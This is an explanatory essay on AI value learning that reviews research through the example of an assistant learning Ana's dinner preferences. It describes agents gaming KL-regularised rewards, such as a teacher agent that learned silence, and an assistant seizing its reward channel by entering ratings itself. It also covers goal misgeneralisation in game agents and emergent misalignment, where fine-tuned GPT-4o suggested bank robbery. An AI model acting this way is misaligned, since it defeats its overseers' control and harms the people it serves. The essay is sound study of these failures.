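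Ana's allergy is an easier case, because a model that leaves it out makes the same mistake at every visit. The hard case requires hypotheses that behave as if someone had designed them to deceive. Another commenter proposed a rule for handling it. Suppose the deceptive hypotheses have a combined weight of at most ε, and the true one has a weight of at least δ. If the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, the deceptive ones can't have changed which action has more weight, so the imitator can safely act. Otherwise it asks. For a person who acts predictably, this takes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions.

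If the deceptive hypotheses together have a thousand times the weight of the true one, the second term is about 1,000, which people could manage. The first commenter accepted the result but thought there was a significant chance the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also pointed out that training a neural network is more like finding one good hypothesis than keeping a list of them, so a network might lack the alternatives needed to detect a disagreement. No one in the discussion had an estimate of the ratio for a real system.

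### How many demonstrations does IRL need?

An imitator only needs to predict what Ana does, but an IRL system also has to estimate the weights in her reward function. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, and ask how accuracy improves as the number of complete demonstrations, n, grows.

Earlier work had shown that the learner's excess error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. A later paper proves that the error, measured as the KL divergence over a whole demonstration, falls in proportion to 1/n. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes 10 times as many demonstrations instead of 100 times. In the simplest case, where Ana is soft-optimal and her actions have predictable results, the expected error approaches d/(2n), where d is the number of features. With ten features and 100 dinners, it is about 0.05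 nats per dinner. The paper also proves that in this case no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors. If Ana doesn't fit the model, the learner approaches the best imitation that the model allows.

The squared error in the weights also falls in proportion to 1/n, but the theorem measures each error by its effect on the recorded behaviour. If the friend comes to one dinner in 100, the assistant needs roughly 100 times as many dinners to estimate the peanut weight as it would if he came to every one. If he never comes, that weight has no effect on behaviour, and the theorem applies only to the other weights.

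Strong values are also hard to measure. If Ana loses 10 points by serving peanuts to her friend, she will do it about once in 22,000 opportunities, as with the door between the two rooms. If she loses 100 points, she will effectively never do it. The assistant would need tens of thousands of visits to distinguish the two penalties. The difference would matter if someone offered the assistant a peanut dish that scored 20 points higher on taste, which would outweigh the smaller penalty but not the larger one.

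Many of these theorems refer to *coverage*, which roughly means how well the data represent the situations that matter. Earlier results on recovering the weights assumed that every state appeared in the demonstrations with some minimum frequency, an assumption that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not need. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage with ratios, dividing how often a plan would lead to a given state and action by how often the data contain it. Suppose the friend came to one recorded dinner in 100 but is about to move in and will eat with Ana every second evening. The ratio for those dinners is 50. The guaranteed accuracy gets worse as the ratio grows, and if the friend was never in the data, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

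### Seven evenings with a tin of beans

A small change of circumstances can sometimes reveal what more data of the same kind can't. Suppose the assistant still can't tell whether Ana soaks beans for the curry or because she enjoys soaking, and someone gives her tins of cooked beans. If a curry is worth 5 points to her and doing without it is worth 0, she will open a tin more than 99% of the time. If she gets nothing from the curry, she will open one about half the time. Each evening that she opens a tin nearly doubles the odds that she likes curry, so seven such evenings multiply the odds by more than 100.

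Observing someone with a different level of patience can be just as informative. With Ana's discount factor of 0.9, soaking is worth 3.5 to her under either explanation. Suppose her sister has the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5, and always cooks the beans after soaking them.

| | If they like curry | If they like soaking |
|---|---|---|
| Value of soaking to Ana | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| How often Ana soaks beans | 97% | 97% |
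| Value of soaking to her sister | −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5 | 3.5 |
| How often her sister soaks beans | 82% | 97% |

After about 24 evenings of watching the sister, the assistant would typically have evidence of 100 to 1 for the right explanation.

Cao and colleagues use a counting argument to show why this works. Ana's complete policy left 1,000 of her 5,000 scores undetermined, but a second policy based on the same scores supplies another 4,000 numbers. This is enough if the two situations differ in the ways specified by their theorem about two environments. A second kitchen identical to the first would only repeat the same 4,000 numbers.

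This makes variety much more valuable than volume, but only if the assistant knows what has changed and what hasn't. It can see that the beans are in a tin, but not that Ana's sister shares Ana's tastes or has a discount factor of 0.5. If the sister soaks beans 82% of the time, she may be impatient, or she may like curry less. Comparing people removes one ambiguity only by assuming that they want the same things. If the assistant doesn't know how Ana plans, no variety of kitchens will identify her mistakes, because the degenerate explanations already fit what she would do in every kitchen.

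Varied data can also let economists predict the effects of some policy changes without inferring anyone's preferences. Rawat and Rust note that this works when past records include enough earlier changes, such as several different tax rates. Similarly, an assistant that had watched Ana in ten kitchens might cook well in an eleventh by noticing how her habits vary, but it still couldn't tell how much better off a change would make her.

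When all the demonstrations come from one environment, choosing among the rewards that fit them requires an extra assumption. Hao and colleagues study how to learn a reward in one environment and use it to plan in another, for example learning from drivers on a test track and then planning for city streets. They select a single reward by fixing the average score of some reference behaviour in each state. In Ana's kitchen, assuming that throwing away soaked beans scores 0 picks out the Ana who likes curry, while assuming that cooking them scores 0 picks out the Ana who likes soaking. Both assumptions fit her behaviour equally well, but they lead to different plans once there are tins in the cupboard.

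Hao and colleagues' guarantees assume that choice has already been made. Estimating the reward first and then planning with it passes errors in the estimate straight into the plan. They solve both problems together, which cancels the main effect of one type of error, and the results in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with their analysis. Their method makes better use of the data but doesn't show that the chosen reward is the right one.

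### Fifteen million votes

The largest collections of data about what people prefer are comparisons. Companies that build chatbots train *reward models* on pairs of answers, where someone has marked one answer as better. The model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

This is the same noisy rationality as in Ana's choice between a curry and an omelette. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

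Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested the effect of increasing the number of comparisons. They took the comparisons from public forums where readers vote answers up or down. They first compared forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter language model on 800,000 comparisons from each, and also tried StackExchange's mathematics board alone. The scores below are percentages, and guessing would give about 50.

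| Training data | Judgements by chatbot users | Questions with checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 |

The source of the data mattered a good deal. With the same number of pairs, StackExchange gave a score nearly 8 points higher than Reddit on the human judgements. But a wider range of topics didn't help, as votes on mathematics predicted chatbot users' preferences as well as votes on all topics did. Wang and colleagues conclude that general preferences carry over between subjects. That seems plausible for qualities that most readers want in any answer, such as relevance, but it is less clear that we can learn anything from votes on mathematics about preferences on which people differ.

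They then trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, models of every size made steadily fewer errors as the number of pairs grew. On questions with checkable answers, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all. Results on subjective judgements showed no clear trend.

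After about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's training error dropped suddenly. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had found a more general way of representing preferences. If they are right, this is a little like the sudden insights that worried Krueger.

More data may still teach a model what people want, despite the flat result on subjective judgements. Wang and colleagues measured the error in the predicted probabilities, and a model can choose the preferred answer more often while its probabilities get no better. Some of the subjective tests also used different judges from the training data, and one relied mainly on GPT-4's opinions, which people checked. Wang and colleagues attribute the flat result to style, because their models became more neutral about length and formatting as training went on, while some of the judges preferred longer or richer answers.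 If they are right, more StackExchange votes were making the models better at predicting StackExchange voters, and the problem was whose preferences the data covered.

Disagreement between people sets another limit. Suppose 60% of readers prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A model that gives each answer a single score will learn a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of short answers. Even with unlimited votes, it will be wrong for 40% of readers, and the pooled votes don't show which readers those are.

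A smaller set of comparisons from the right people can be more useful. Wang and colleagues trained their forum-trained models further on three sets of human preferences, with 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. Many test results improved by more than 5% compared with training on those sets alone. The gains were larger with fewer examples, and exceeded 10% on some tests.

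## What happens when partly learned values meet a new situation?

Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of imitation rests partly on the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. In a discussion of their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter agreed with the conclusion but objected to this step. The commenter argued that nobody has ever been able to take such control, so we have "zero data" on what people would do if they could.

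Another participant replied that we still know a lot about people. Very few would want human extinction, which would kill their families and friends and leave nobody to admire them. Someone with $10 million has little reason to take big risks to reach $10 trillion, and an accurate imitator would share that attitude. There would also be many imitators, and none would become all-powerful overnight.

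One commenter would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without others' consent, if they could get and spend it. The commenter was "pretty confident" that few people would choose extinction, but noted that this was an extrapolation, not an observation. On this view, imitators are safe because they won't be very powerful.

The reply is convincing about extinction but less so about control. Its author accepted that there would be a significant risk of tyranny if a random person suddenly gained power over everyone. Both participants were using how people behave in ordinary circumstances to predict how they would behave in a situation nobody has been in. A learner has to do the same, and its answer depends on its prior. In the first example of Ana's friend, the odds began at 8 to 1 against her caring about his allergy, and observing 100,000 dinners without him would not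 change them.

No test on past dinners would reveal this error. It matters when the friend finally comes, and it can matter much more if the assistant is trying to maximise a reward as well as imitate Ana.

### Staying close to a prediction of Ana

Developers often train a language model to predict what people write and then train it further to earn a reward. Because the reward is imperfect, they try to keep the result close to the original model. *KL regularisation* means penalising or limiting an agent's KL divergence from a more trusted base policy while it learns to earn reward. The divergence, KL(π ‖ b), has the same formula as a prediction error, with the agent's policy π in place of the true probabilities and the base policy b in place of the predicted ones. Applied to whole sequences of actions, it measures how much evidence an observer would collect, on average, that the agent was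 acting and not the base policy. If the base policy serves peanut noodles one time in 1,000 and the agent always serves them, one such dinner adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, to the divergence. If the base policy would never serve them, the divergence becomes infinite, so any finite limit rules the noodles out.

Some other measures of distance lack this property. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen and colleagues, considers a limit on the total variation distance, which is based on differences between probabilities instead of ratios. Even if Ana herself were the base policy, such a limit would let the agent move a little probability to an action she would never take. The paper proves that only actions that maximise the reward would gain probability.

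The base policy is usually a prediction of what people do, and even a good prediction can give some probability to actions a person would never take. Suppose Ana would never serve her friend peanuts, but an imitator gives this a probability of 1%. The imitator still predicts Ana very well, with an error of only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from Ana is infinite, because one time in 100 it does something she would never do.

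### Why the imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

Cohen and colleagues show that this gap is largest in new situations. Suppose the imitator is an ideal learner that weights every program by its length. Suppose also that Ana's friend is about to come to dinner for the first time.

1. Take any program that predicts Ana's actions. Write a second program that does the same until the friend comes to dinner, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
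2. If the addition takes 30 bits, the second program starts with about a billionth of the first one's weight.
3. Until the friend comes, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes that ratio.
4. The same addition works for every program on the list. When the friend arrives, the altered programs therefore hold at least about a billionth of the total weight, and the imitator must give the reward-maximising behaviour at least that much probability.
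5. An agent that adopts this behaviour pays at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, however many dinners follow.

The agent is penalised only once because the imitator's next prediction takes the agent's own actions into account. After a few reward-maximising dinners, the altered programs have predicted well, so the imitator gives them more weight and predicts more such dinners.

The argument works only for behaviour with a short description. "Serve the tastiest dish every night" takes few bits to describe. A particular list of 1,000 dinners, each chosen at random from three dishes, takes about 1,585 bits, and an agent would incur a penalty of roughly 1,100 nats for following it. Simple behaviour therefore carries a small penalty for the agent even when it is nothing like Ana's.

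The general theorem concerns any event E that happens for the first time. Write ξ for the ideal learner's predictions and h for the history so far. For any target v below the highest expected utility available according to ξ, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies, in bits,

KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)).

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, U is the utility function the agent maximises, and ξ(h) is the probability the learner assigned to the history h. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. If U only adds up rewards, K(U) is tiny. The last term is harder to interpret, but one can choose v to make the product a fairly simple number.

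The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because first-time events become harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the passing of time, which keeps producing first-time events. The ten-thousandth dinner, for example, has never happened before, but "ten-thousandth" takes hardly more bits to describe than "hundredth". An agent could imitate Ana until that dinner and then behave differently.

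The bound doesn't show that every limit fails. If its four terms add up to 200 bits, or about 139 nats, a lifetime limit of 20 nats might prevent the agent's switch. But a limit that looks strict for each action can be loose over a lifetime, since 0.01 nats per action adds up to 1,000 nats after 100,000 actions.

Cohen and colleagues take the claim that earning a lot of reward is harmful from other work, since the theorem does not show it. That work argues that a very capable agent could secure the highest reward by seizing control of the system that supplies it. If Ana rates each dinner in an app, for example, an assistant would get the best ratings by entering them itself.

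### The teacher who said nothing

Real language models aren't ideal learners, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They had it write the student's side of a conversation and trained an agent to write the teacher's. For each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a smaller model rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The base policy was Mixtral's prediction of what the teacher would write, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

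With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the smaller model scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more reward. It used much of its budget in the first few turns, after which staying silent used very little. With 10 nats, the agent didn't have enough budget to guarantee empty replies, but it used almost all of it trying to make them more likely, with moderate success.

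Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the teachers in pairs. The figures are how often it preferred the teacher that was allowed to depart less from the base model.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

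A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the model of human conversation but moved further from real conversations. Doubling the length of the conversations with the same total budget left empty replies about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20.

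This is good evidence that an optimiser can push a predictive model into a simple, inhuman pattern for little penalty, but it doesn't confirm the whole argument. Cohen and colleagues point out that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning the most reward, so the experiment didn't test whether the best policies are generally simple. It also used one task and seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

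### When the reward leaves a value out

The silent teacher was merely unhelpful. To see when optimisation does serious damage, suppose the assistant has learned that Ana wants tasty, cheap dinners and has given her friend's safety a weight of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a model of this problem with these assumptions:

- A person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
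- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.
- A robot's reward increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The robot keeps improving its reward as far as resources allow.

They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute it is rewarded for.

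Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, for a total of 16, and the robot is rewarded only for the first two. As it shifts resources towards them, utility rises to 20 when all four equal 5. But the robot keeps going, and if no attribute can go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 for each of the first two and zero for the others, a total of 14.1. Someone who checked only partway through would have thought the reward was working well.

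How bad the final outcome is depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can fall below any level if the attribute's minimum is low enough and if, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. The second condition roughly means that nothing can compensate for an attribute that keeps getting worse.

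Suppose Ana has an hour to make dinner for a friend with a peanut allergy, and spends ten minutes of it reading labels and washing peanut traces off the pans. An imitator that didn't understand why would probably copy the habit anyway. An assistant that optimises for good taste and low cost, and has mistaken the ten minutes for inefficiency, would spend them on the sauce. The friend's safety would fall to its minimum, even though the assistant didn't intend to harm him.

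This outcome depends on safety competing with taste or cost. If peanut-free dinners were both tastier and cheaper, the same assistant would protect the friend by accident. If the omitted value were a preference for blue plates, serving dinner without any would be harmless.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by updating the reward as the world changes. Ana could correct the assistant every week, but this protects her friend only if she notices the unread labels before he comes to dinner.

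### Planning for the worst remaining reward

An assistant could also avoid treating an unknown weight as zero. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a hand-written reward. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward on maps with only dirt and grass and forgets that the robot might meet lava. A robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive through the lava.

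The robot treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes she is more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces on the maps she had in mind. On those maps, a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the robot considers both. It then samples possible rewards from its posterior and chooses the path whose worst score across those samples is highest.

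The same reasoning applies to behaviour. Suppose that, for taste and cost, noodles are worth 3 to Ana and a peanut-free curry is worth 2. Suppose also that her weight on serving her friend peanuts could be −100, 0 or 100, with equal probability.

| Dinner | Weight −100 | Weight 0 | Weight 100 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut noodles | −97 | 3 | 103 | 3 | −97 |
| Peanut-free curry | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

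An assistant that maximises the average serves the noodles, as if it were certain of the weight. One that plans for the worst case serves the curry, even though it has never seen the friend. In simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, planning for the worst case made the robot enter lava less often. The problem became much harder when the robot had to rely on a classifier that was trained only on familiar terrain and sometimes mistook lava for the target.

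Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the method, which is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. In the kitchen example, giving the friend any dinner is new. If that might also be worth −100, the curry's worst score falls to −98, and an assistant that scores sending him home as 0 will do that instead of feeding him.

Where to set zero reward is a further assumption, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this choice of reference point affects worst-case planning. They got the best results when they compared each path with typical behaviour on the training maps. Their method also requires the possible rewards to include one close to the true reward, and it has to solve planning problems while it is still inferring the reward.

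Worst-case planning doesn't solve the problem of Ana's planner and reward function with their signs reversed. If the assistant considers both R and −R, a dinner worth 2 might be worth −2, and one worth −100 might be worth 100, so the safest choice is the dinner that matters least to Ana. Given a curry worth 2, an omelette worth 1 and noodles worth −100, the assistant would avoid the noodles, but it would also pass over the curry for the omelette, whose worst score is −1.

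### Letting Ana go first

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) apply a similar idea to an agent that receives rewards but is unsure how the world works. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until they cover a chosen share of the total, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case reward among those models. Because such an agent would rarely try anything new, it can hand control to a mentor. It does this when every plan has a worst-case value of zero, or when the mentor would do sufficiently better under a random draw from the agent's beliefs.

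Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent avoids unprecedented events by using a construction much like the one that undermines KL regularisation. They alter the true model of the world so that the reward is zero for ever after some event, such as the friend eating peanuts. Until that event happens, the altered model fits the data as well as the true one. As long as the agent still considers the altered model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks Ana. If Ana never serves her friend peanuts, the agent probably never will either, even if nobody tells it about the allergy.

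The probability that the agent never causes a given event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − ρ) / (c × w),

where ρ is the share of the posterior that the agent covers, w is the initial weight of the true model, and c is the altered model's weight as a fraction of the true one's. If the alteration takes 20 bits and w is one half, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider all but about five billionths of its posterior. Covering 95% would guarantee nothing.

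The agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. But the guarantee covers only events that have never happened before. If Ana once served the peanut dressing by mistake, the guarantee no longer protects the friend from peanuts in general. Cohen and Hutter also offer no efficient algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

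In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) propose a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. An agent used to 0.9 has at most 0.1 to gain from a new scheme. If L is 100, the agent will avoid the scheme if it assigns a chance of about one in 1,000 to ending up permanently at −100. A mentor takes over when the expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times. In the version they analyse, the chance of starting a random handover falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. They prove how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor, whereas the 2020 paper proved only that it eventually would. They also prove that the agent's own optimising never triggers a sufficiently simple new event before a mentor does.

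### Don't do anything I mightn't do

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy for KL regularisation is to change the base policy. In place of an ordinary imitator, they use the one that asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree. As long as the true model of Ana is on its list, this imitator never gives an action more probability than she would, and therefore

KL(π ‖ imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ Ana).

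Any agent that stays within 10 nats of this imitator also stays within 10 nats of Ana. If one model on the list assigns zero probability to peanut noodles when the friend is there, so does the imitator. An agent that might serve them then has an infinite divergence from the imitator, which exceeds any finite limit. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

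Sometimes the models disagree so much that no action is acceptable. The agent then needs to be able to refuse to act and, ideally, to ask a person. Someone may therefore have to stay available, although the imitator's requests become rarer over time.

The rule also limits what the agent can achieve. In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one reader suggested that anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another replied that rewards can be extrapolated further than normal behaviour, because we might be glad if an AI cured malaria by steps no person would take. Cohen and colleagues accept some loss of this kind and aim for performance that is "decently superhuman" but not catastrophic.

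The largest obstacle is computation. Cohen and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate or closely approximate this imitator, so they couldn't test it on a language model as they had the ordinary kind. Training several models and comparing their predictions might be a start. But if none of them accounted for the friend's allergy, their predictions would all favour the noodles, and the agent would have no reason to ask. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend the approach where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

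## What goals do neural networks learn from few examples?

The calculations about Ana's friend assumed a learner that favours short descriptions. A neural network has thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them little by little until the outputs match the data. Training usually doesn't measure the length of a description, so the calculations might not apply to real networks. Researchers can test this by training a network on data that fit more than one goal, then putting it in a situation where those goals lead to different behaviour.

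### Why networks favour simple functions

Large neural networks do well on new cases, although by the textbook account they should do badly. A network with more parameters than data points can fit its data in a vast number of ways, and most of these give nonsense everywhere else. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) investigates why networks do well, using a system small enough to analyse in full. The network receives seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer. The inputs could be seven facts about an evening, such as whether the friend is coming, and the answer could be whether Ana serves peanuts. There are 128 possible kinds of evening, so a complete function is a string of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3 × 10³⁸.

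Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 answers perfectly. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better on the other cases than guessing. The networks did much better when the function they had to learn was simple.

To find out why, Mingard and colleagues looked at what a network computes before any training. They set the parameters at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting function each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function f fell off roughly as

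2^(−K(f)),

where K(f) is the function's complexity. This has the same form as the simplicity prior.

The strength of the bias matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. A weight of 2⁻ᴷ for each function cancels that growth, so every level of complexity gets about the same total weight. If the weight were 2^(−0.9K) instead, the functions at complexity 120 would have about 1,000 times the total weight of those at complexity 20, and the learner would tend to pick a function that is too complicated. Mingard and colleagues produced this effect with a type of network whose bias weakens when the initial parameters are more spread out. In one version with a weakened bias, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the trained network did significantly worse on simple targets.

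For K, Mingard and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv complexity instead of the length of the shortest program, which nobody can compute in general. Lempel–Ziv complexity is related to the methods that compress computer files, and roughly counts the new patterns that appear in the string of 128 answers. A string of 128 yeses scores low, and so does one that alternates between yes and no. The binary digits of π score high because they show few repeated patterns, even though a short program can print any number of them. Other measures of complexity gave similar results.

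The measure also scores only a network's answers, not how it produces them. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations of Ana yield the same policy as the true one, so they would all get the same score. The experiment is therefore evidence that networks are biased towards simple behaviour, but it doesn't show how a network would divide Ana's behaviour into values and mistakes.

A bias toward simple functions matters for the friend's allergy, because ignoring the allergy changes the answers. "Peanuts every evening" is a simpler string than "peanuts unless the friend is there". In tests with three target functions, the network with the strong bias most often settled on a function simpler than the target. As the amount of training data grew, the functions it found came closer to the target's complexity. But the analysis assumes that the training cases are a random sample. If the friend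 is absent on all 64 training evenings, what the network does when he comes depends only on its bias.

Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, although these networks were too large for the full calculation. They suspect that other biases, which come from the training procedure, also matter a lot in language models such as GPT-4. Their results make it plausible that large systems are biased towards simple goals, although they didn't test goals.

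### The coin at the end of the level

The classic tests of what goals neural networks learn come from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

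The designers supplied the correct reward here, so nobody had to infer it from behaviour. But "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the network couldn't tell from the rewards which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues compare this with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. They expect a network to learn a substitute goal when that goal depends on simpler features than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback.

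When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and more variety helped further. But 2% of a large dataset is still many examples. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, trained its agents on 100,000 levels, 2% of which is 2,000. By contrast, a friend who came to 2% of Ana's dinners would appear only twice in 100 evenings. The result is good evidence that rare cases can correct the goal an agent learns from a huge dataset, but it doesn't show whether two examples would be enough.

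*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of each level and then found coins placed anywhere. Agents in a maze needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and it went to the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, so that going to the corner didn't always work. The agents still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

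In another maze, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The designers might have meant "yellow things" or "diagonal lines", and the training data didn't favour either goal, so only the network's own biases can explain why it followed the colour.

An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to its reward. In one game, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys limited the score. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

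The claim that the CoinRun agent's goal was to go right is an inference from its behaviour, and a goal of going towards a tall, left-facing wall would explain the same runs. Langosco and colleagues tested the two explanations in further experiments, and the results favoured going right. They also found that the part of the network that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to value a particular location.

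Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of a run. The agent may be pursuing some reward function, or it may be following a fixed rule with no aim. If the run is more probable under the first explanation and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, the agent has misgeneralised. An observer can therefore be confident that an agent has a goal without being sure what it is, just as the assistant can recognise that Ana plans before it knows what she cares about.

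*Goal Misgeneralization* varied the training levels, but later work also let a *CoinRun* agent keep learning after training, in levels where the coin had moved. The agent got no information about rewards in those levels, but it learned to go for the coin. It had at least seen levels where the coin and the end were in different places. That would help an assistant only if it could learn from the friend's first visit before it had to cook for him.

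### From bad car advice to bank robbery

An agent that learns CoinRun from scratch has no other source of information about what people want. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human text, and developers then adapt it with *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with code that contained a security hole. They reported that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

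Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and give each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each type of answer. When a user asked the copy trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

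The control copies, which were trained on correct answers, didn't become misaligned, so neither the subject nor the extra training caused the change by itself. The bad-advice datasets all had a similar effect, stronger than that of insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor.

Wang and colleagues measured misalignment with 44 questions. Another model judged whether each answer showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power did not count on its own. Wang and colleagues also report that Turner and colleagues (2025) got misaligned answers 40% of the time from models with as few as 14 billion parameters, while 99% of answers stayed coherent.

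The training data would also have fitted a narrower goal of giving bad advice about cars and good advice about everything else. A calculation in bits suggests why a model might not learn that goal. Suppose that each hypothesis has a penalty in bits, and that the hypothesis with the lowest total is the most probable. "Good on everything" starts with the lowest penalty. "Bad on everything" starts 10 bits above it, and "bad on cars only" starts 15 bits above it because it also has to name the exception. Each bad answer about cars is four times as probable under either bad hypothesis as under the good one, so it adds 2 bits to the good one's total. Similarly, each good answer about health adds 2 bits to the total for "bad on everything".

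| Training data | Good on everything | Bad on everything | Bad on cars only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 20 bad answers on cars | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 bad answers on cars | 12,000 | 10 | 15 |
| 20 bad answers on cars and 10 good ones on health | 40 | 30 | 15 |

The first 20 answers rule out the good adviser. After that, more bad answers about cars would not change the odds between the other two hypotheses, which stay at 32 to 1 in favour of general badness. Ten good answers on another subject would reverse those odds. These numbers are invented, but there is evidence for the preference they illustrate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) credit Soligo and colleagues with showing that the general solution is much easier to reach in training than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

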